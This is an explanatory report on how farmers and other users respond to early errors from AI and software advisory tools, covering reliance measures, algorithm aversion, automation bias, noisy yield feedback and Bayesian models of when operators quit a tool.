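# Early Failures of AI Advice and Later Reliance by Farm Operators

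## Farm operators, advisory tools and two ways reliance goes wrong

Farmers and farm workers have long taken advice from neighbours, input dealers, vets and government field staff. Some advice now comes from software, such as weather forecasts on a phone, alerts from sensors on animals or in the soil, and chatbots that answer questions about crops and livestock. These advisory tools recommend, forecast or warn, but the operator (the farmer or farm worker) decides whether to act, usually without training in how the tool works. Every advisory tool is wrong some of the time. After its early errors, operators may stop using it, follow it too readily, or learn from the errors when to follow it. Evidence on which of these happens comes from decades of studies of farmers adopting and dropping technologies, and from experiments on how people respond when an algorithm errs.

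Suppose a maize farmer installs a forecasting app in April. In her third week the app forecasts steady rain, she plants, and a dry fortnight kills the seedlings. This is an early failure, meaning wrong advice in the first few uses or the first season, before the operator has a track record to judge by. Researchers worry about two possible responses. She may delete the app and go back to watching the sky, losing the benefit of its correct forecasts. Or she may blame bad luck and keep planting and spraying by the app's forecasts, whether or not they are right. It would be better, but harder, to keep the app and learn which forecasts to doubt.

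Either mistake can be expensive. iAfrica reports that Cyclone Freddy cut Alex Maere's corn harvest in Malawi from 850 kilograms to 8 in 2023. Maere turned to Ulangizi, a government-backed chatbot developed by Opportunity International. He followed its advice to plant potatoes alongside his corn and cassava, and earned more than $800 in a year. This is one case, and nobody knows what he would have earned without the chatbot, but a farmer who had stopped using it after one bad answer would have had no chance of that gain.

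A 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in China's Anhui province, lost his sesame crop after following an AI chatbot's advice. He was sceptical when he first learned of AI software in 2025, according to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026). But its advice on fertilizer and pests repeatedly proved sound, and he came to ask it about everything, he told reporters in yam News' *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026). On July 10, 2026, he asked for a complete plan for spraying his ten hectares of sesame by drone. The chatbot proposed mixing two insecticides with two weedkillers, one of which was fomesafen, which is approved for soybean fields but not for sesame. By the next day the sesame was withering, worse hit than the weeds, and Wu put his loss at 150,000 yuan or more. He had never noticed the small print above the chat warning that answers might contain errors.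 His case shows how much an operator who has stopped checking can lose by following a single piece of wrong advice, though it is not an example of early failure, since the tool's first advice was sound.

### Forecasts, alerts and chatbots

Advisory tools spread partly because human advisers are scarce. Extension agents train and advise farmers in the field, and most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Extension agents, crop advisers, vets, input dealers and lead farmers are all intermediaries, people who pass advice on to operators or help them judge it.

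A forecast gives the operator an event and a time, such as rain tomorrow or the start of the rainy season in three weeks. When that time comes, the operator can see whether the forecast was right, even if they did not act on it. Researchers call this information outcome feedback. Daily forecasts provide it every day, but seasonal forecasts provide it once a year, so an operator may need a decade to see ten results.

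Sensor alerts concern the present. A collar that measures a cow's movement may signal that she is in heat or falling ill, and the operator can go and look at her. If she is neither, the alert was a false alarm, a warning of something that does not happen. A miss, the failure to warn of something that does happen, is harder to catch because no alert prompts the operator to check. The operator may find a sick cow days later, or never learn that a cow came into heat.

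Chatbots answer whatever the operator asks, on matters from pests to commodity prices, as Kpodo (2026) notes in *Beyond the model*. According to the World Bank, one chatbot, from the non-profit Digital Green, has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. The answer is often a plan of action, and the operator may learn whether it was right within a day, as Wu did, or only at harvest, when weather, seed and soil have also affected the result. In 2024 Asaf Tzachor of Reichman University and colleagues warned that farmers in Africa might act on flawed answers from ChatGPT, according to *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024). Their research concerned versions 3.5 and 4, which have long since been superseded. But in 2026 an informal comparison in Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions* still found that some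 general chatbots did fairly well while others gave incomplete or potentially harmful answers for Pennsylvania conditions.

### Trust, reliance and a hundred pieces of advice

Most of this research follows John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that each can occur without the other. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it is the best option available, and someone who generally trusts an adviser may reject a particular recommendation. A farm operator may well follow a chatbot he distrusts because no extension agent is within reach.

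People's ratings of their trust in an AI system, or their reliance on it, only partly predict whether they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the system's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had medical doctors work through 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI adviser and rate their trust after each one. The doctors accepted 26% of the adviser's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. Trust therefore shifts behaviour considerably, but the highly trusting doctors still turned down most of the wrong advice. A survey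 that asks farmers how much they trust an app is a poor substitute for observing what they do with it.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator can fall short of it in two ways, and each has its own measure. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and its measure is the share of the wrong advice that the operator follows. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, measured as the share of the right advice that the operator rejects. Take an operator who receives 100 pieces of advice in a season, 80 of them right:

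| | Followed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All advice | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Her over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and her under-reliance is 10/80, or 12.5%. Someone with only the usage log would know that she followed 85% of the advice but could not work out either figure. An operator who rejected 15 of the wrong pieces and nothing else would also have followed 85%, with over-reliance of 25% and under-reliance of zero, and so would one who followed every wrong piece and rejected 15 right ones. Many experimenters still report follow rates. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which counted responses to wrong advice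 separately, participants overrode that advice only 40.0% of the time, and 37.7% when it came with an explanation.

The operator in the table is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. If she had ignored 15 pieces at random, she would on average have followed 68 right ones and 17 wrong ones, rather than the 70 and 15 she did follow. If each decision is a plain yes or no, she took 75 correct actions (following 70 right pieces and rejecting 5 wrong ones), but she would have taken 80 by following everything. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if a tool's errors are random and nobody can spot them, the best policy is to follow it always when it is more accurate than the operator and never when it is less. A high over-reliance figure therefore doesn't prove that an operator is being foolish. The figure also gives every error the same weight, though one may lead to a wasted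 walk to the barn and another to the loss of a field of sesame.

Neither share accounts for what the operator would have done without the tool. If she already planned to spray on Tuesday and the app recommends Tuesday, spraying that day is not evidence of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide before and after seeing the advice, and count only the cases in which the first decision differed from the advice.

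The correction can be large. Suppose the operator's own plans already matched 50 of the 80 right pieces of advice. On the other 30, she switched to the advice 20 times and kept her plan 10 times, so she rejected a third of the right advice that could have helped her, not an eighth. Suppose too that she would have made the same mistake unaided on 9 of the 20 wrong pieces. On the other 11, her own plan was right and she gave it up 6 times, which is 55% rather than 75%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the share of correct decisions in each of these groups, as "relative positive AI reliance" (20 of 30 here) and "relative positive self-reliance" (5 of 11). Srinivasan and Thomason also used the stricter count, so their 26% is not comparable with the 75% in the table.

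Experimenters can ask participants for a decision before showing them the advice, but on a working farm nobody usually writes down the operator's plan before the alert arrives. Field researchers therefore mostly have to use the simpler shares, if they can get even those. The experimental evidence is limited too, because in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers rather than people with expertise in the task. The reviewers also found little work on how reliance develops over time, which is needed to understand the effects of early failures.

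### Giving a tool up

Abandonment means that an operator stops using an advisory tool, or leaves it running but ignores it, which goes further than rejecting one piece of advice. An operator who ignores every alert has zero over-reliance and 100% under-reliance, so she would get a perfect score in a study that measured only over-reliance.

Agricultural researchers have an older term, disadoption or discontinuance, for giving up a farm technology or practice after adopting it. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who wrote *Diffusion of Innovations*, divided it into two types, which Chinseu, Stringer and Dougill (2019) set out in *An Empirically Derived Conceptual Framework to Assess Dis-Adoption of Conservation Agriculture*. A farmer may drop a technology or practice for a better one (replacement discontinuance) or because its performance was disappointing (disenchantment discontinuance). An early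 failure would lead most directly to disenchantment. A count of lapsed users mixes the two types, since a farmer who has moved to a more accurate forecasting app and a farmer who has given up on forecasts both stop logging in.

Rogers also described adoption as a sequence of knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Early failures occur during implementation, when the farmer first uses the innovation, and Chinseu and colleagues say adoption researchers have generally neglected that stage. In Malawi, they traced disadoption to national policy and the conduct of promoters as well as to farmers' experience, so poor performance is only one of several reasons farmers quit.

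A low opinion of a tool also does not show that the tool's errors caused that opinion. Fertilizer Daily (2026) reported a survey of 400 farmers in which 52% said that AI and data-driven tools currently brought their operation no meaningful benefit. That group may include farmers who tried such a tool and lost confidence in it, as well as farmers who never used one.

### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

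In 1997, long before farm chatbots existed, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying too little "disuse", and treated them as opposite failures, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Two lines of research have since developed around these failures.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five studies, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. All participants then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or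 their own. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate. Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better than the human. Seeing a human make mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

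People tend to forget that, in the same data, participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. That fits with Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. People may well start out favouring algorithms and turn away from them once they see errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits. Typically, a pilot acts on a false warning even though the other instruments contradict it, or misses a fault because no warning came.

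Algorithm aversion suggests that the maize farmer will drop the app after the dry fortnight, while automation bias suggests that she will go on planting by it. This apparent conflict comes partly from what the researchers asked people to do. In that first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten paid rounds, which is close to deciding whether to keep an app. Automation bias concerns how a person responds to each message from a system already in use. The same operator could show both, deleting a frost forecast app after one bad night but spraying whatever the chatbot proposes.

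Participants also differed in how easily they could see the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every practice forecast, so every mistake was visible. Automation bias does harm when people do not check, and they may then never notice an error. On farms, some errors are easier to detect than others. The maize farmer could see that no rain fell. Wu could see that his sesame was dying, but he learned that the fomesafen had killed it only when he went back and asked the chatbot.

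## Whether the operator notices that the advice was wrong

A failure changes an operator's reliance on a tool only if the operator notices the failure and blames the tool. Wu connected his dying sesame with the chatbot's spraying plan because the damage appeared within a day. If the same mixture had only cut his harvest by a tenth, he might never have suspected the plan.

A maize farmer whose app forecast steady rain before a dry fortnight first has to see that her seedlings died. She can see this easily, but a dairy worker cannot easily see that sensor collars have failed to signal a cow in heat. The farmer then has to judge what would have happened if she had ignored the app. She might have planted that week anyway, in which case the forecast made no difference. Finally, she has to decide what killed the seedlings. The forecast was wrong, but the seed may also have been old, cutworms may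 have eaten the roots, or she may have planted too shallow. If she blames the seed, she will change her seed dealer and keep planting by the app.

A farmer can check a rain forecast by seeing whether it rains, but advice to spray against blight is harder to judge. If she sprays and no blight appears, the spray may have worked or no blight may have been coming, and the field looks the same either way. A tool that recommended spraying every week could be wrong for years, and she would see only the bill for chemicals. If it wrongly told her not to spray, she would find diseased plants within weeks. An operator who judges a tool by the failures she can see may therefore badly misjudge its accuracy.

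### One plot against another

Yield is often what farmers care about most, but it is a poor guide to whether one piece of advice was right, because it also varies from plot to plot for unrelated reasons. Suppose a chatbot recommends a planting method that cuts yield by 8%, and a farmer tries it on one plot and compares the harvest with that of a plot she farms in her usual way. If plots vary independently with a standard deviation of 20%, about two-thirds of them fall within 20% of the average, and variation that large can easily hide the 8% loss.

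The difference between two such plots has a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28.3%, which is larger than that of either plot alone. The real loss of 8% is only 0.28 of that standard deviation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the advised plot looks worse only about 61% of the time, compared with the 50% of the time that a coin toss would be right. In the other 39% of cases, the bad advice seems to have helped.

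Comparing more pairs of plots helps, but slowly, because averaging divides the noise only by the square root of the number of pairs. With nine pairs, the advised plots look worse on average about 80% of the time. Reaching 95% would take 34 pairs, or 17 years for a farmer who compares one pair in each of two seasons a year.

The assumption of 20% is, if anything, generous. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, grew maize at five research stations in Uganda. On plots with traditional seed and no fertilizer, the standard deviation was 29% of the average yield. In surveys of Ugandan farms, after allowing for each farmer's usual yield, it ran from 26% to 55% within a survey year and reached 70% when they pooled the years. The same calculation with those figures gives:

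| Standard deviation of yield | Chance that one comparison shows the 8% loss | Pairs of plots needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (assumed) | 61% | 34 |
| 29% (research stations) | 58% | 72 |
| 55% (farms, most variable year) | 54% | 256 |
| 70% (farms, years pooled) | 53% | 415 |

Neighbouring plots on one farm share soil and rain, so they probably differ less than the lower rows imply. The bottom rows better describe a farmer who has no second plot and has to compare this year's harvest with last year's.

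Farmers face much the same problem with fertilizer, which Bold and colleagues studied. They bought 369 samples of urea from 129 shops and found that it contained on average 31% less nitrogen than it should. Based on their trial results, a shortfall of that size reduces the maize yield from traditional seed by about 700 kilograms per hectare, but yields on plots with the same inputs varied with a standard deviation of about 770 kilograms. They also simulated farmers who already knew how nitrogen affects yield and drew perfectly logical conclusions from their harvests. Those farmers soon detected fertilizer that was mostly filler. But for almost the whole range of substandard fertilizer in the shops, most of them still could not confidently conclude that it was bad after several plantings. By the same reasoning, operators would quickly catch a disastrous advisory tool but might keep using a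 moderately wrong one for years.

### Blaming the wrong thing

The same noise can also turn people against a good product. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) reports that multiple studies have established that nearly all fertilizer in East Africa is of good quality, which conflicts with the Ugandan tests. Farmers nevertheless believe that much of it is counterfeit or adulterated. When a poor harvest follows the use of good fertilizer, a farmer may blame the fertilizer for what was really bad luck or poor crop management. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes hindered learning about quality, which helps explain how a false belief can persist even after a farmer has used the product many times.

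In *Misperceived quality*, Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues (2023) sampled fertilizer in an important farming region of Tanzania. Its nutrient content met industry standards, but farmers were willing to pay less for it because they suspected adulteration. In *Restoring Trust*, a randomized trial, Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024) told sellers and farmers in some Tanzanian markets that the urea there had tested well. Farmers' opinion of the fertilizer improved, and they bought and used more of it. Farmers could not have determined from their own harvests which laboratory was right about the Ugandan urea.

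Operators can make the same mistake about advisory tools. With the 20% standard deviation, advice that raises yield by 8% will look harmful in 39% of single comparisons. Noisy results alone are therefore no reason to expect over-reliance rather than abandonment. When the evidence is this weak, a sensible operator will mostly keep her initial opinion of the tool, whether she trusted it or not.

### Eighteen years of not measuring

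Operators also learn little from results they never look at. For *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) surveyed 489 Indonesian seaweed farmers with about 18 years' experience on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces, called pods, and attach them to lines in shallow water. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best.

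The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers and found that pod size mattered. In one version, farmers cut pods as they always did, and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. The median farmer could raise his income by about 7% by using the best of the three groups instead of his own average size. In the other version, which tried a range of set weights, the median gain was about 38%. Both figures are projections that assume past prices and no other changes in method. The farmers did better on the distance between pods, which they paid attention to. Most already used about 15 centimetres, and for 80% of those tested, that was the better of the two distances tried.

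Hanna and colleagues explain this by limited attention. A farmer could track dozens of things, and he ignores those he thinks are unimportant. Because he ignores pod size, he cuts pods of many sizes, and every harvest contains evidence that size matters. He cannot use that evidence because he does not know which size grew where, so he goes on believing that size is unimportant no matter how long he farms.

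The farmers in the trials saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting. At the first follow-up, their pod sizes had not changed detectably compared with those of a control group. Enumerators then gave each farmer a table of his own results that highlighted the best size. About two months later, the share who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to the control group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier (the average at the start was 106 grams). The pod-size estimate is imprecise. A further breakdown also showed that farmers whose results favoured larger pods had already enlarged them by the first follow-up. Some farmers may therefore have learned something from taking part, but the table seems to have had a larger effect.

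An operator who doesn't record which fields she treated on an app's advice is in much the same position as a farmer who doesn't know his pod sizes. At the end of the season, she has only a general impression of the app because she can't use her harvest to judge its advice.

### Insect labels that only some people could check

Knowledge of the subject lets people catch errors without waiting for an outcome. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested how this knowledge affects people's response to early errors. They recruited 116 people and analysed data from 111. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

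All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each came with a label that appeared to be from an image classifier and a highlighted area that was supposed to explain it. An entomologist on the research team had actually prepared the labels and made 19 of them correct (47.5%). Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw the 21 wrong ones first. Participants had to judge for themselves whether each label was right. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

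The order of correct and incorrect labels affected trust among people trained in entomology. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group, and their trust rose only slightly when the labels became correct. One noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but had found its early misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive. Of the 27 people in this group, 11 wrote that they had not trusted the system at all, and only 8 wrote that their trust had grown. Trained people who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost some of it when the errors began. Afterwards, 21 of these 28 people described this change.

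The order made no significant difference to the novices. They overestimated the system's accuracy in both conditions, although each had looked at 21 wrong labels in a row.

Nobody had to act on a label, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance. The researchers also recruited the experts and novices separately, so the two groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of insects. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might react as the experts did if they could judge the errors correctly. If so, being able to see the error protects people, whether that ability comes from expertise or something else.

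### Conversations with and without the right answers

Lay people can also see errors if someone tells them the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told some participants the right answers but not others. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the participants were American undergraduates and the adviser was GPT-4.5, a model since withdrawn, instructed to argue for an answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and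 the researchers counted how often the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, with 123 participants, people learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the adviser that had been right all four times before persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. The second experiment, with 128 participants, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. In that experiment the advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, so their earlier accuracy made almost no difference.

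The third experiment, with 420 participants, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% of participants gave in to the adviser that had always been right until then, and 21% gave in to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

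These four percentages all measure over-reliance, because the advice in the last conversation was false. Feedback protected people with a consistently bad adviser but not those with a good one, two-thirds of whom abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of. They had learned how often the adviser was right, which did not help them recognise that it was wrong this time.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. It used adults recruited online, and all the decision-makers received feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, GPT-5's rate was 90% if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they get evidence of errors, rather than building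 it up from a low start. The results broadly support this, though in one exploratory comparison a perfect record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%.

People sometimes noticed falsehoods but did not hold them against the adviser. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback agreed with the model 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. They therefore resisted many of the false claims, yet by the fifth conversation those who had heard only false claims were no more sceptical than the others. In the second experiment, 89% of people with the always-wrong adviser followed it in the last conversation, although in a survey afterwards they rated their adviser as incorrect more often than people with the always-right adviser did. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their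 own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the adviser deliberately made the best case for a falsehood, whereas a farm chatbot errs by accident. Both differences from a farm setting probably raised over-reliance. But participants also got immediate, indisputable feedback, which probably lowered it. Farmers waiting for a harvest rarely get such feedback.

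### How far farmers count as novices

The insect and chatbot experiments suggest that non-experts are at greater risk of over-relying on a tool without noticing than of abandoning it. That seems right for tools that people trust from the start and whose errors stay hidden. But the participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues were not professional forecasters either, and they turned away from an accurate model after seeing it make mistakes. East African farmers who cannot check the quality of fertilizer also distrust it more than laboratory tests warrant. Which risk is greater therefore depends less on the operator's general expertise than on whether she can see the error and what she thought of the tool beforehand.

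Farmers know a lot about their own fields, but their knowledge has gaps. The seaweed growers understood spacing well but knew little about pod size. *Technology adoption and farmer beliefs* (Harou and Tamim, 2024) found that farmers in Tanzania who learned that their soil was of higher quality became more likely to apply fertilizer, which suggests that some had been wrong about their own soil. The farmers whom Bold and colleagues surveyed guessed on average that 38% of the nitrogen was missing from the urea in their nearest shop, close to the 31% measured in the laboratory. But individual guesses ranged from 0% to 90%, so a farmer relying only on his own judgment could be badly wrong.

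Wrong advice is even harder to notice when it concerns disease. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested how well people in East Africa could recognise cassava diseases and mite damage from photographs of leaves. Farmers identified 18–31% correctly, extension officers 40–58%, and Nuru, a phone app that diagnoses plants through the camera, 65%. The app was wrong about a third of the time, and most farmers would have had trouble telling when. The test was artificial, since each photograph stayed on the screen for only 15 seconds and a farmer normally sees the whole plant over many weeks. Even so, a farmer who disagrees with such an app about a leaf has little reason to assume he is right.

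A general sense of expertise does not seem to help either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more accurately at first, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Being confident and correct about the particular question did help. In the researchers' model, someone who was right but only 50% confident would give in 82% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who was right and 90% confident. But confidence alone was a poor guide, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

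None of these studies observed farmers encountering a tool's errors, so applying the findings to farms takes some guesswork. A farmer can probably spot a wrong rain forecast, or a false alarm about a healthy cow, about as well as the entomologists spotted a mislabelled butterfly. When a tool misdiagnoses a leaf or recommends an unsuitable weedkiller, his position may be closer to the computing students'. To reject the chatbot's mixture, Wu needed to know that fomesafen is not approved for sesame, and he could not have learned that by looking at his field.

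## How a run of good and bad advice leads an operator to stay or quit

An operator who can judge every piece of advice may still drop a good tool or keep a bad one, depending on the order of its successes and failures. Suppose the maize farmer can tell whether each forecast was right, and blames the app only for the wrong ones. She does not know how often its forecasts are right, so she holds a range of guesses, some more plausible to her than others.

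Statisticians often describe such a range with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is a curve over every possible accuracy x from 0 to 1 with a height proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean, a/(a + b), is her best single estimate of the app's accuracy. An app with accuracy x has probability x of making a right forecast, so under Bayes' rule a right forecast multiplies the curve by x, which raises a by 1. A wrong forecast multiplies it by 1 − x, which raises b by 1, so in effect she keeps one running count of right forecasts and another of wrong ones.

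She starts at Beta(3, 1), as though she had counted three right forecasts and one wrong one, so her first estimate is 75%. Suppose following a right forecast leaves her $45 better off than having no app, and following a wrong one leaves her $55 worse off. At accuracy p she gains 45p − 55(1 − p) dollars per forecast on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.55. In the simplest version of the model, she quits as soon as her estimate falls below 55%.

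| What she has seen | Belief | Estimated accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | Stays |
| One failure | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | Stays |
| Two failures | Beta(3, 3) | 0.50 | Quits |
| Eight successes | Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | Stays |
| Eight successes, then two failures | Beta(11, 3) | 0.79 | Stays |

The operator stops using the app if it fails twice at the start. If the same two failures come after eight successes, she still thinks the app is more reliable than she did on the first day. Both responses are reasonable, because two failures are a much larger share of what she knows about the app in the first week than they are later.

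Early luck can also keep an operator using a bad tool. Suppose the app is right only half the time, so that she would be better off without it, but its first two forecasts happen to be right. Her estimate rises to 5/6, or 0.83. If successes and failures are evenly mixed from then on, it takes more than 34 further outcomes to bring the estimate below 0.55 (after 34 it is 22/40, or exactly 0.55). Real outcomes come in streaks, and a bad streak can make her quit sooner. With random outcomes, about half of the operators in her position would quit within 18 further forecasts, but 31% would still be using the app after 34.

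The same arithmetic gives the share of operators who quit a good tool and a bad one when all of them start at Beta(3, 1):

| Accuracy of the tool | Quit within 2 uses | Within 7 | Within 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 56% | 77% | 100% |

Every operator eventually quits the bad tool, though some take a long time. About one in twelve or thirteen also quits the good tool, and roughly half of those do so after its first two pieces of advice.

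Some models of farmer learning don't allow for quitting. Sadoulet (2016), in *Review of Theories of Learning for Adopting*, describes the target-input model, in which a farmer who has switched to a new technology never goes back. He knows how the technology works except for the best amount of some input, and each harvest improves his estimate of that amount, so his expected profit can only rise. This may fairly describe learning to grow a new seed variety that is known to be good. But an operator with a new advisory tool doesn't know whether it is any good, and her experience can lower her opinion of it as well as raise it.

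### Why early quitting lasts

Once the farmer deletes the app, her estimate stays at 0.50, because she no longer sees the forecasts that might have raised it. An operator who overrates a tool keeps using it and so keeps seeing evidence against it. As a result, underrating a tool lasts longer than overrating it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. They showed that people who repeat what has worked are biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new or risky ones.

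An operator can come to underrate an app without deleting it, just by using it less after a poor start. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) works through a case in which a learner tries an option whose payoffs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After two tries, she takes ten more if her average so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. Her final average is below zero 58.7% of the time, even though the true value is zero. If her first two tries averaged +1, the ten new results dilute them, and she can expect to end near 1/6. If they averaged −1, she gets only one new result to offset them and can expect to end near −2/3.

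Careful reasoning does not fully remove the problem. Denrell proved that learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly are right on average, but that most end up with too low an opinion when payoffs follow bell curves and learners sample more after a good start. A smaller number with higher opinions balance them out. A survey of lapsed and current users could therefore find that most underrate a tool even if all of them reasoned well.

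Learning more slowly offers some protection, but Denrell and March also pointed out that slow learners persist longer with options that really are poor. Suppose another farmer in the Beta model starts at Beta(7.5, 2.5). His estimate is also 75%, but he holds it as firmly as if it rested on ten outcomes instead of four. Two early failures lower it only to 63%, and he would quit only after four in a row. However, if the tool is right half the time and its successes and failures are evenly mixed, he needs more than 40 outcomes to give it up, compared with more than 16 for the farmer who starts at Beta(3, 1).

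Quitting at 0.50 may also be a mistake by the farmer's own standards, because one more forecast would teach her something. Following it costs her $5 on average at that estimate, but if it turns out right, her estimate rises to 4/7, or 57%, and each later forecast is worth about $2.14 to her. If it turns out wrong, she loses $55, which the $5 average already includes, and quits. Since she thinks the two results equally likely, the trial is worthwhile if she would have at least five more occasions to use the app. Sadoulet notes that in models of forward-looking farmers, a farmer may accept a loss now if she expects to gain more from what she learns. A daily forecast provides five occasions within a week, but advice on which variety to plant takes five years at one planting a year, and a farmer who could not survive a second dead crop has good reason to refuse the trial.

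### When use fails to correct an overrated tool

Using an overrated tool corrects an operator's opinion of it only if she notices its failures, and missing a small share of them is enough to keep her using it. Suppose a tool is right half the time. If she mistakes a tenth of its failures for successes, she counts 55% of its advice as right, which is exactly her quitting level. If she mistakes half of them, she counts 75% as right, and her opinion does not fall from its starting level however long she uses the tool.

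Biswas (2026) bases a simulation on a similar assumption in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. Its 400 simulated users can do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or accept it after checking. They learn the truth about the AI only when they check. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a weaker signal, biased towards optimism. Checking takes effort, so users who think well of the AI have less reason to do it and are less likely to find out if they are wrong.

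People have shown a similar pattern when they had to learn how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that participants who first did tasks with AI were more likely to choose it again for easy tasks. They also agreed less than others that working alone had been faster, although participants in general thought the easy tasks would be quicker without AI. Experience did not correct the illusion because someone who has done a task one way cannot observe how long the other way would have taken.

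### What a farmer can learn without using the tool

Whether an early quitter stays away depends on whether she can still check the advice after she quits. The maize farmer can, because she sees whether it rains. If she keeps the app on her phone without acting on it, or hears the same forecast on the radio, she can go on counting how often it is right and wrong. A single right forecast would raise her estimate of its accuracy from 50% to 57%, above the level at which she quits.

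An operator who ignores fertilizer advice cannot learn from her own field whether it was good. If a chatbot recommends a second dressing of urea, she has to buy it and spread it to find out what it does. Operators who quit early are most likely to quit permanently with this kind of advice, and its results are also the hardest to judge from a harvest.

An operator who takes a break from a chatbot may also lose what she had learned about it. In Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, a decision-maker's information becomes more precise each time she accepts an opportunity and returns to a baseline each time she rejects one. The same may happen to an operator who stops using a chatbot for a season if its developer replaces the underlying model in the meantime, because her counts of good and bad advice describe the old model.

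Neighbours can supply the missing results. *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) tracked a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households over time to study the high-yielding seeds of the Green Revolution. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to adopting them, but the barrier shrank with experience. Farmers' own experience and their neighbours' experience both raised their profits from the seeds. But farmers did not fully account for how much their experiments helped the rest of the village, so they had too little incentive to be the first to try the seeds.

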